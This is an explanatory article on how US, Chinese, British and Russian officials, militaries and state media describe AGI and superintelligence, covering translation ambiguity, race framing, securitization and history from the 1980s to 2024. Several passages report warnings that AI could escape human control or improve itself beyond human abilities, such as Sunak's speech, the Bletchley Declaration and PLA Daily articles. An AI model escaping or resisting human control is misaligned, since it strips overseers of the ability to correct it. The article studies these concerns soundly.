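# How governments, militaries and state media describe AGI and superintelligence

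## What the terms mean and how to read an official statement

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most kinds of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. For a long time, mainly researchers, novelists and, later, a handful of companies used these terms. Since 2023, governments, armed forces and state-linked media (outlets that a government, ruling party or armed force owns, funds or directs) have also adopted them, above all in the United States and China. They mostly use the terms to discuss which country will hold power and what a state must do before a rival builds such systems. How much readers should conclude from an official statement depends on what the speaker meant by the terms and how far that speaker can commit a state.

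### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

One of the earliest uses of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). According to *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud warned that if advanced AI could run military production by itself, a confrontation between roughly equal sides would become unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start its build-up first, and once the forces were in close contact, the first to strike would have the advantage.

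METR has collected several later definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind researchers proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and on that scale ChatGPT already counted as emerging AGI. Other definitions set a threshold for profits ($100 billion) or for growth in the world economy (10% a year). METR reserves the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months. A government could truthfully announce AGI under one of these definitions while still being years away from it under another. In February 2026 a group of philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists argued in *Nature* that AGI already exists, according to a news item in HKU's interpreters' glossary, *artificial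 general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that AI systems cause by improving their own successors. AI does part of the research that produces the next AI, the next one does that research better, and the time between generations shrinks. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who called the first "ultraintelligent" machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it stayed docile. This idea matters more for strategy than the other two because an explosion could widen a lead of a few months until no rival could close it. Without one, the country in second place would probably catch up, as countries in second place usually have. Anyone who claims that the first state to reach AGI wins everything is assuming an explosion or something very like it, even if they don't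 say so.

Officials and military writers often don't distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2024). That is a demanding definition of AGI, but the commissioners added that such systems "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University Press, treats the two terms as synonyms. Since 29 September 2026 the US executive branch has used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for all AI.

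Legislators have been vague in a different way, by using terms without defining them. Senator Mike Rounds's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon and defined AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress set up a very similar body, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence law. The section defines "innovation ecosystem" but not "artificial general intelligence", which it uses four times. It also uses "general purpose artificial intelligence" three times without indicating whether the two terms mean the same thing.

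### One Chinese phrase, two meanings

Chinese uses one phrase, 通用人工智能, for both artificial general intelligence and general-purpose AI. The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general", which can describe a general mind or a general-purpose tool. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, lists three translations in use: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Heide also cites the state-run *Economic Daily*, which defines the term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition describes much more than a versatile tool, but it doesn't mention matching humans.

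Specialists disagree on terms even within one institution. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses "general artificial intelligence" to mean computers that reach or exceed human skill at most or all tasks. The centre's translators chose "general purpose" in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), an interview with the AI scientist.

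China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026 as its guide to policy until 2030, shows what hangs on the choice. In one sentence the planners encourage innovation in several technologies, such as AI agents and AI in robots, and then add a last clause: 探索通用人工智能发展路径. It can go into English in two ways:

- Explore paths for developing artificial general intelligence.
- Explore paths for developing general-purpose AI.

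If the phrase means "artificial general intelligence", the Chinese state has put human-level AI on its research agenda, and an American official who already believes in a race will see China as the competitor. If it means "general-purpose AI", Beijing wants adaptable software for factories, hospitals and ministries, an industrial policy that gives a rival little reason for alarm. Both translations appear in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments in which Paul Triolo used the first and Johanna Costigan the second. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. A commenter on an online post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, replied that the phrase has been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Whether anything was new in 2026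 therefore depends partly on the translation.

The context doesn't settle which meaning the planners intended. In the next sentence they pair general-purpose language models with models for particular industries, which favours the tool reading. But general-purpose AI was already on phones across China by 2026, and planners seldom "explore paths" to something people already have. Elsewhere in the plan, a list of brain-science projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", where the comparison with the brain favours the human-like sense. Under either translation, the verb "explore" is weak and the clause is short. Costigan also points out that the government's work report for 2026, which covers only the year ahead, doesn't mention AGI. The wider dispute over AGI's place in Chinese policy depends partly on how this phrase is read. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly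 Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* represents one side. On the other, Chan (2026) told a House committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

### Framing, race framing and securitization

Framing means choosing which features of a subject to stress, so that one definition of the problem and one remedy seem natural. Suppose an AI system finds thousands of flaws in common software. Without saying anything false, one official could present this as a maintenance problem, which prepares the audience for faster repairs, while another could present it as a new weapon, which prepares the audience for secrecy and export controls.

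Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* gives examples from the United States: Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI described China as "determined to overtake us by 2030". The framing assumes that the rivals are pursuing the same goal, that there is something like a finishing line, and that the first to reach it will gain most of the benefits. Each of these claims needs separate evidence. ChinaTalk concentrates on the first, since the framing fails if China is not rushing to build AGI.

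A statement can use competitive language without framing AI development as a race. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina collection, sets the American aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" beside Chinese planners' talk of winning "the strategic initiative" and storming "heavily fortified positions". Both sides use martial language, but a country can hold more or less of the initiative for decades without anyone having to reach a finish line first.

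Securitization theory goes further by treating security as a speech act, a case where "by saying the words, something is done", as in betting or naming a ship (E-International Relations, *Securitisation Theory*). Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its fullest statement in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Their account has five parts. A speaker, usually someone with authority, points to an object whose survival is at stake, such as a nation, an army's ability to deter attack or humanity as a whole. The speaker then names a threat to that object's existence, not just an ordinary harm. If an audience accepts the claim, an exceptional measure that normal politics would not allow becomes legitimate, such as emergency powers or the seizure of private property. The move "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", in words quoted by Critical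 Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025).

Readers most often forget the audience. According to another introduction from E-International Relations, a speaker who presents something as a threat to survival has made only a "securitizing move", which succeeds only if the audience agrees. Zweibelson makes one openly when he urges military leaders to treat AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization" and not as one more arms race. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) applies the test of audience agreement to American warnings about Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware. European firms, publics and policymakers may accept the threat, or their good experience with the equipment may outweigh it.

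Not every scholar keeps all five parts. Floyd drops the approving audience and the requirement that the threat be existential, and looks at whether someone acts and justifies the action by the threat. This version suits governments that can act by decree or in secret, without persuading anyone. The original has the practical advantage of letting an observer see a move fail. In both versions, calling something securitization does not accuse anyone of lying, because the threat may be real.

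### How far a source commits a state

A statement about AGI carries more weight in a statute than in a television channel's opinion column. The table ranks official and semi-official sources by how strongly they commit a state to act.

| Rank | Source | What it commits the state to | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law or order | The specific acts it requires, until someone repeals or replaces it | Officials must do this much, and no more |
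| 2 | Leader's speech | A direction for subordinates, usually without money or deadlines | The leader wants this priority known; orders may follow |
| 3 | Strategy document | Broad aims, seldom enforceable duties | Relative priorities, judged by space, verbs and budgets |
| 4 | Party or military newspaper commentary | Nothing directly | Editors consider the view acceptable for officials or troops to read |
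| 5 | Staff-college essay | Nothing | The idea is in circulation among officers |
| 6 | State-media opinion piece | Nothing | The government tolerates, and may like, this image of itself |
| 7 | Advisory commission | Nothing until a legislature or ministry acts | Some appointed advisers want this |
| 8 | Government-funded think tank | Nothing | Analysts near government think this worth studying |

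Even the highest-ranking statements commit governments to less than their vocabulary suggests. In Section 1535, Congress required the Pentagon to form its committee by 1 April 2026, hold a meeting at least every three months and report by 31 January 2027. The arrangement lapses at the end of 2027. The committee must analyse which technologies could lead to AGI and whether adversaries are pursuing it, but the section doesn't require anyone to build it.

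The best way to judge how much a speech or strategy matters is by what subordinates do next. According to Heide, China's Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, endorsed the development of 通用人工智能 in April 2023. Within weeks, Beijing's city government published plans to subsidise computing power for developers of large models. A Politburo statement ranks with a leader's speech, and local officials plainly took this one as an instruction. Five-year plans need to be judged the same way. Ben Murphy, in the DigiChina collection, calls the 2026 plan long on aspirations and short on specifics.

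From the fourth rank down, a text shows what people near power may say or want to hear. *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of China's armed forces, reviews its articles for agreement with party and military positions, so a commentary there has passed a check that an academic's blog has not, but it is still not doctrine. When Tian (2025) wrote for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that breakthroughs in AI and robotics would let China "lead the next wave of industrial revolution", CGTN attached a notice that the views were the author's own.

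Advisory bodies are easy to overrate because their reports look official. The U.S.-China Commission put a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported, but it can only make recommendations. *questions unasked and unanswered*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, suggests that someone inserted the passage, since its phrasing doesn't match the rest of the report. With think tanks, it helps to check who funded the particular study. RAND does much of its work for the US government, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) comes from an AGI programme that a RAND team started on its own initiative and funds from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

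The order of the lower ranks is a judgement, and other readers might swap a pair. The ranking measures only commitment, not reach or accuracy. A commission's slogan can be repeated more widely than a statute, and a staff-college essay can be more accurate than a president's speech.

### An invented example

Imagine that a deputy defence minister of a fictional country, Norland, signs this commentary in the army's newspaper:

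> The first country to build artificial general intelligence will dictate terms to all others. Our rival is months away. If the nation is to survive, the army must take charge of every large data centre this year.

The speaker is the deputy minister, the threatened object is the nation, the threat is a rival's AGI, and the exceptional measure is a military takeover of private property. The audience is the cabinet or parliament, because one of them has to be convinced to hand over the data centres. The officers who read the paper lack that power. The first sentence is entirely race framing, and "months away" comes with no evidence.

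The minister also does not define AGI. If the term covers general-purpose systems already on sale, the rival has them now and is not dictating terms to anyone. If it means a system that sets off an intelligence explosion, the first sentence is at least coherent, but the minister would need to argue that such an explosion would happen.

The text belongs at rank 4. The minister's signature gives it more weight than most commentaries, but it is still an article, not an order. A careful reader may infer that the editors found the view acceptable and that somebody in the ministry wants those data centres. If the cabinet then decrees the takeover, the matter has moved to rank 1 and the securitization has succeeded. If parliament refuses, there was only a securitizing move. An intelligence officer in the rival capital who reads the article and reports that Norland is seizing its data centres has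 treated a rank 4 text as rank 1.

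## AI as a contest between states before AGI entered official language, 1980s to 2022

Governments were describing AI as a contest between nations about forty years before they began to talk about AGI. The first contest, between Japan and the United States, ended in the early 1990s, so historians can compare what officials said about it in public with what they believed and what the spending produced.

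### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge as well as calculate. The project's engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows, and planned to run it on many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project cost ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

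Part of the aim was national prestige. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who helped to evaluate the project, recalled that Japan wanted to refute the charge that it only exploited knowledge from abroad. For that reason it planned to share its results with other countries, which suggests that it was not seeking a decisive lead. Foreigners nevertheless called the project "Japan's challenge", and *Project START* recounts that new computing programmes soon began in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe in response. Creative Computing (1984) told American hobbyists that the Japanese were planning to package and sell knowledge the way other nations sell energy or food.

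The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had a plan of its own. In DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency promised computers with "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and tied them to three military uses:

- A driverless reconnaissance vehicle would cross up to 50 km of country at speeds of up to 60 km/h.
- A "pilot's associate" would take over routine work in the cockpit and give advice in combat.
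- A battle management system for an aircraft-carrier group would guess the enemy's intentions and propose responses.

Some of the targets were far beyond existing technology. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's navigation system would need 6,500 rules, each a piece of human expertise coded for a computer, and would have to apply rules 7,000 times a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 applications a second. The agency expected the first five years to cost about $600 million.

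In the plan, DARPA cited the need to hold off "massed forces" and the economic value of the technology, and did not rest its case on Japan. But *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, says that invoking Japan did more than anything else to sell the programme in Congress. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had visited Japan and come back thinking that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later confessed. He said the purpose of the trip had been to gather material for this argument.

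Congress needed little persuading. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist long funded by DARPA, had just published a book with the writer Pamela McCorduck warning that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee and recommended DARPA as one of the bodies that could respond. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior congressional staff member, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat" and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year. In the terms of securitization theory, the audience (Congress) had accepted the threat before the speaker (DARPA) made its case. President Reagan signed the funding into law that December.

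Cooper's confession is a recollection from years later, and officials sometimes like to make their past decisions look cunning. But it is consistent with the written plan, in which DARPA made its case without using Japan as an argument.

Neither country got the machines it had announced. Shapiro judged that the Japanese engineers had reached their technical goals but had not shown that logic programming was better than the alternatives, partly because they had built their applications in an artificial setting rather than with people who needed them. Bibel (1992) was more favorable in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praising the large gains in speed from parallel processing. The press was harsher, as the New York Times headline *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) suggests. The project did, however, train hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers.

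The American programme spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's associate. The navy got two useful planning systems, and speech recognition met or exceeded its targets. Some people say that logistics software called DART did enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything the programme had spent on AI. By then DARPA had quietly changed its goal from machine intelligence to faster computing. Roland and Shiman found that Congress never asked for an accounting.

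The American lead over Japan in AI grew during those ten years, so the programme looks like a success if it is judged as a race. But if Cooper and Kahn were right about Japan, the lead would probably have grown anyway. The programme got its money because it was presented as a race, and Congress learned almost nothing from that framing about whether the technology would work. Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two senior computer experts on a Pentagon advisory panel, doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed, but their dissent appeared deep inside a report published a year after the money was approved.

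### AlphaGo and China's plan for 2030

The next burst of official rivalry began in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, three games to none in Wuzhen. Go has more possible positions than any computer could search, and Chinese writers have long used it as a model of strategy.

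The American analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that the victory over Lee had prompted seminars within the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Influential PLA strategists, she wrote, thought that a machine's win at a game of encirclement showed AI's potential to plan operations and make decisions in combat, perhaps better than a general could.

AlphaGo showed that machines could master a very hard problem with fixed rules, but it left open how they would cope with an enemy who changes the problem. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about military command than it seems. Both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise against itself millions of times, while commanders have none of these advantages. DARPA had given an example of an enemy changing the problem in 1983. A computerised radar was supposed to follow every aircraft in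 view, until the other side sent planes in groups of four that suddenly split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle and lost them all, and engineers needed several days to correct a fault that any human operator could have understood at once.

In July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Officials had started work on it before the match, so the defeat cannot have prompted it. The plan described AI as a new focus of international competition. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and reach a world-leading level by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan also called for AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment.

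Foreign officials usually cite China's 2030 goal as a plan to dominate AI. The planners wrote that China should become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, which can mean either "the world's primary AI innovation centre" or "a major AI innovation centre in the world", because Chinese has no articles and 主要 can mean "main" or "major". The separate aim of "world-leading" technology supports the more ambitious reading. But the planners measured success largely by how big industries grew and how widely AI was applied, and they did not present 2030 as a deadline after which a country that had fallen behind could never catch up.

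### How intelligentized warfare entered Chinese doctrine

Chinese military theorists fitted AI into an existing account of history, which they divided into stages, each with its own technology. Since the early 2010s they had expected future wars to be "informatized", meaning that the side that gathered and used information better would paralyse the enemy's command. Intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes command, weapons and decisions, became the next stage. Iida traces the idea through *PLA Daily* and other Chinese publications in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*.

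Chinese writers disagreed about how new warfare with AI was. In July 2018 Li Shijiang and colleagues at the PLA's National Defense University described it as a revolution like those brought by gunpowder and the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, from an army infantry college, had argued that March that it was the highest form of informatized warfare. If AI only improves the existing kind of war, the country with the best forces today keeps its advantage, but a new kind of war gives a weaker military the chance to overtake it. Wang Li, who worked at a research academy of a state-owned electronics group, had already argued in 2017 that the first power to make the breakthrough would dictate the rules of warfare.

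Chinese military writers also considered how much to leave to machines. Yuan Yun and colleagues at the PLA's Academy of Military Science proposed dividing decisions by level of command. AI would make many tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence, where people are too slow, and do some of the planning of campaigns. People would decide when to start or end a war and would control weapons that could cause mass casualties. Li Minghai of the National Defense University went further, suggesting that advances in neural networks might eventually let AI deepen its self-awareness and make strategic decisions without human involvement. Li's suggestion was the closest any of these writers came to AGI.

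An article by Li in *PLA Daily* discussed "algorithms competition", early warning and pre-emptive attack, and showed an unsettling interest in striking first. In January 2019 The Washington Times (2019) introduced it to American readers as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI, although it was an academic's commentary and not a plan.

The idea then entered more authoritative official texts. The Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper based its strategy on informatized local wars. The 2019 edition added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon", which turned a subject of newspaper debate into a government position. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, gave the idea much more prominence. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls this edition a decisive turn in doctrine that made intelligentized warfare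 the dominant model of future conflict.

That may be a little strong for a textbook. The 2013 edition, which dealt with informatized war, also came from a different institution, the Academy of Military Science, which matters when comparing the two. Mayer also sees an opening for AGI in the 2020 book, but relies on a 2024 article for the Chinese view of AGI. Most of the PLA's own arguments about AGI date from later years.

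### Putin's remark to schoolchildren

On 1 September 2017, the first day of the Russian school year, Vladimir Putin gave an open lesson to students in Yaroslavl, which schools across the country could watch. He told them that AI was the future of all humankind and brought enormous opportunities, but also threats that were hard to predict. He said that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

Putin added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that if Russia led in the field it would share its knowledge with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. That promise can reasonably be doubted, but he was mainly encouraging teenagers to study science, while also warning against domination.

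Journalists and analysts mostly repeated one sentence of Putin's. Within days, Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between nations for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Academic articles and policy papers later cited Putin's remark alongside China's 2030 goal, as though the two were equivalent declarations of intent. China had a ministry-level programme to pursue its goal, whereas Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019. Putin was also talking about AI in general, so his remark is not evidence that Russia was pursuing AGI.

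### The warning about race rhetoric

That November, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished a short paper on this kind of language, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's new ambitions and companies' competition for scarce talent. They distinguished three dangers, according to how far the race goes.

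The first comes from talk of a race, even if nobody is racing. Deciding how to use a powerful technology well takes time, expert argument and public consultation. People who believe that the winner will take everything come to see these as delay, and to see foreign colleagues whose help they need as opponents.

The second danger is a real race, which talk of a race can help start. If two laboratories are equally advanced and only one skips three months of safety tests, it gains a three-month lead. Each therefore has a reason to skip the tests, even if both would prefer that everyone did them. Governments can cut corners on regulation for the same reason. A race also raises the risk of conflict, since a state that expects to lose may act before its rival gets too far ahead.

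The third danger is that, if AI is as powerful as the rhetoric implies, winning the race would concentrate power in whichever group controlled it. Developing AI fastest is no evidence that a group would use that power well.

The third danger requires AI that gives its owner a lasting and decisive advantage, which in practice means something like AGI or an intelligence explosion. The second requires only that people think the lead is worth the risk. The first requires very little, and Strategic Computing is a fair example. DARPA's leaders did not believe they were behind, yet talk of a Japanese threat helped them get $1 billion with little scrutiny of the technology. The 1980s contest does not support the fear of war, though Japan, unlike China, was an American ally.

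The warning had little effect on how people talked. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) found that the rhetoric of a US–China "AI arms race" had grown more prominent over the previous five years.

### The American commission of 2021

Before AGI entered official language, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave the fullest official version of the race framing. Congress created the commission as an advisory body in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners wrote that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that it "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

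The commissioners had a fairly ordinary idea of winning. They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025, federal spending on non-military AI research of $32 billion a year by 2026, more skilled immigrants, and a lead of at least two generations over China in making advanced chips. A country can hold, lose and regain any of these advantages. The commissioners also wanted some limits on the competition, and asked the United States to affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

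The commissioners concluded that the United States was in a contest it had to win. They based their case on AI that already existed or that they expected soon, in intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Although the report ran to more than 700 pages, AGI had almost no part in the argument, which did not depend on machines matching the human mind or improving themselves.

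## General AI enters official documents, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike AlphaGo, which was superhuman at one board game, ChatGPT could draft a letter, explain a law or write a short computer program, and officials could try it at their own desks. Soon afterwards *PLA Daily* published the Chinese military's first public discussion of it, as Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The *PLA Daily* author thought that ChatGPT might help with gathering information and influencing opinion, but that human inventiveness could still give an army an advantage. Over the next two years, general AI moved from commentary like this into texts that national leaders approved or signed.

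### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

On 28 April 2023 China's Politburo met to discuss the economy. The official summary has one sentence on general AI (通用人工智能), in which the leaders called for attention to its development and to preventing risks, and for a good environment for innovation. According to Heide, no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. Irene and Westgarth noted in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* that this was apparently also the first time the phrase had appeared in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. Lower-level officials had used the phrase for years. In 2019 the newspaper of China's top prosecutors printed an article on criminal responsibility for the acts of "AGI robots", and in 2021 Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park".

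The phrase can mean either human-level AI or general-purpose AI, so the Politburo may have been setting a very ambitious scientific goal or just asking for Chinese equivalents of ChatGPT. The context favours the second reading. The sentence appears in a passage about modernising industry, after instructions about electric cars, charging stations and power grids, which would be an odd place to announce a bid for strategic supremacy. Beijing's city officials also responded as if the Politburo had asked for better chatbots. They planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre, form a partnership of nine organisations to supply training data, and require security assessments for models that could sway public opinion.

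There is some evidence for the more ambitious reading. The city also wanted research on reasoning, AI agents and alternative routes to general AI, which goes beyond copying ChatGPT. At least one scientist close to the leadership had also used the term in its strongest sense. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a 2021 paper in which Gao Wen, who had led a Politburo study session on AI, and several colleagues warned that an AGI might improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic".

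The Politburo was most likely backing large language models, though it probably knew that some Chinese scientists expected much more powerful systems to follow. Its next study session on AI was in April 2025. The official headline, in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), called for an approach "strongly oriented toward applications", which also fits the view that the Politburo had industry in mind.

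### Britain's turn to catastrophic risk

British and American leaders adopted the more dramatic vocabulary, partly after hearing it from AI companies. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) recounts that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of several companies. President Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning", and the subject reached the UN Security Council. O'Shaughnessy worried that such talk would push decisions about AI into bodies like the US National Security Council, which concentrate on rivalry between great powers and exclude civil-rights groups. The paper also doubted that superintelligence was near and suggested that progress might stall. AI has since improved too quickly for that doubt to carry much weight, but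 the concern about who takes part in decisions doesn't depend on it.

On 26 October 2023 Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London, a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) first discussed chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. He then said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call "super intelligence". He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

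This has most of the parts of a securitizing move, with a head of government warning that humanity could become extinct. But Sunak asked for no exceptional measure. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk, acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen, and declined to "rush to regulate". His remedies were a government institute to test AI models, building on £100 million already invested in a taskforce, and an international panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. That is a reasonable response to a very serious but unlikely danger, since research imposes much less on people than emergency powers do.

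Journalists emphasized different parts of the speech. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, suggested nicknaming the prime minister "Dr Doom". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* led with his reassurance, and reported experts' complaints that he was still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harm AI was already doing.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system might not do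 what people want it to. They promised to study these risks together and to develop policies at home, which they accepted might differ between countries.

The declaration uses the term "frontier" AI and does not contain the words AGI, superintelligence or extinction. Frontier AI mainly means general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. That definition changes as the technology advances, so governments could sign without agreeing on whether human-level AI was possible. The United States and China both agreed that frontier AI could be catastrophic, but the declaration imposed no binding duties and did not mention military use. China did not support a separate American-led declaration on military AI that same month, according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

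The significance of China's signature is unclear. In October 2023 Xi had launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which included a call to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", so the declaration matched what Beijing was already saying. But Sheehan points out that Chinese officials also feared exclusion from international rule-making, and that signing secured them a role in it without imposing any new requirement.

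In a major policy document in July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leaders called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The Chinese word they used, *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. They placed the clause near food safety, drug safety and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere, which suggests that they were thinking more about large-scale accidents than censorship. An official explanation of the document mentioned jobs and privacy but not loss of control, while an article in the party's main newspaper called for research into "frontier safety technology". Chinese leaders seem to have taken the danger from AI more seriously over time, though Sheehan judges that they worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States.

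### What Chinese military writers expected in 2023

The diplomats at Bletchley had avoided military AI, but *PLA Daily* discussed it throughout the year. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's army, examined all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Reading them all guards against picking only the alarming ones. Takagi chose that year because it followed a party congress at which Xi had mentioned intelligentization three times. The term appeared in 132 of the articles, and many of those pointed to four areas where AI could be useful.

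| Area | Articles | What writers expected AI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | Speed up commanders' decisions, predict how a battle will develop and eventually write whole operational plans |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | Let machines attack in swarms, strike from the deep sea and guard long borders |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | Fit disinformation and deepfakes to particular audiences |
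| Situational awareness | 10 | Sort the flood of data from satellites, sensors and the internet |

"Cognitive domain operations" is the PLA's term for efforts to influence how an opponent's leaders, troops and public perceive events and make decisions. Other articles covered training, logistics and weapons development.

Some writers expected AI to take over decision-making in three phases. At first it would advise commanders, for instance by finding similar wars in history. Next it would turn a commander's guidance into full plans for reconnaissance and firing. Finally it would dominate the whole process from planning to combat. They argued that AI could surpass most commanders by citing its scores in American exams, including a bar exam in which it had beaten more than 90% of candidates. This is weak evidence, because an examiner knows the right answers and isn't trying to deceive the candidate.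 Others suggested that AI might learn war without human experience, as AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had learned Go without any human games, but war has no fixed rules to practise on.

The newspaper's writers also admitted a long list of risks:

- Unmanned weapons could escape their operators' control or start a war that nobody intended.
- Operations could move faster than politicians could follow, so that a crisis escalated out of control.
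- Biased training data could cause malfunctions, and an enemy could corrupt the data deliberately.
- Much military data comes unlabelled and full of the enemy's deceptions, which makes it hard for AI to learn from.
- Systems with no empathy or understanding of the laws of war could kill civilians indiscriminately.

The articles differ on general AI. One argument was that AI could approach but not surpass human intelligence until a technological "singularity" arrived, so people would remain in charge of the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Another was that a large enough model might suddenly become much more capable, after which AI would upgrade itself rapidly and fight in ways that existing theories of war could not explain. This second argument is close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but its supporters used it to argue for designing new forms of warfare, and Takagi does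 not report any call for a crash programme to build AGI.

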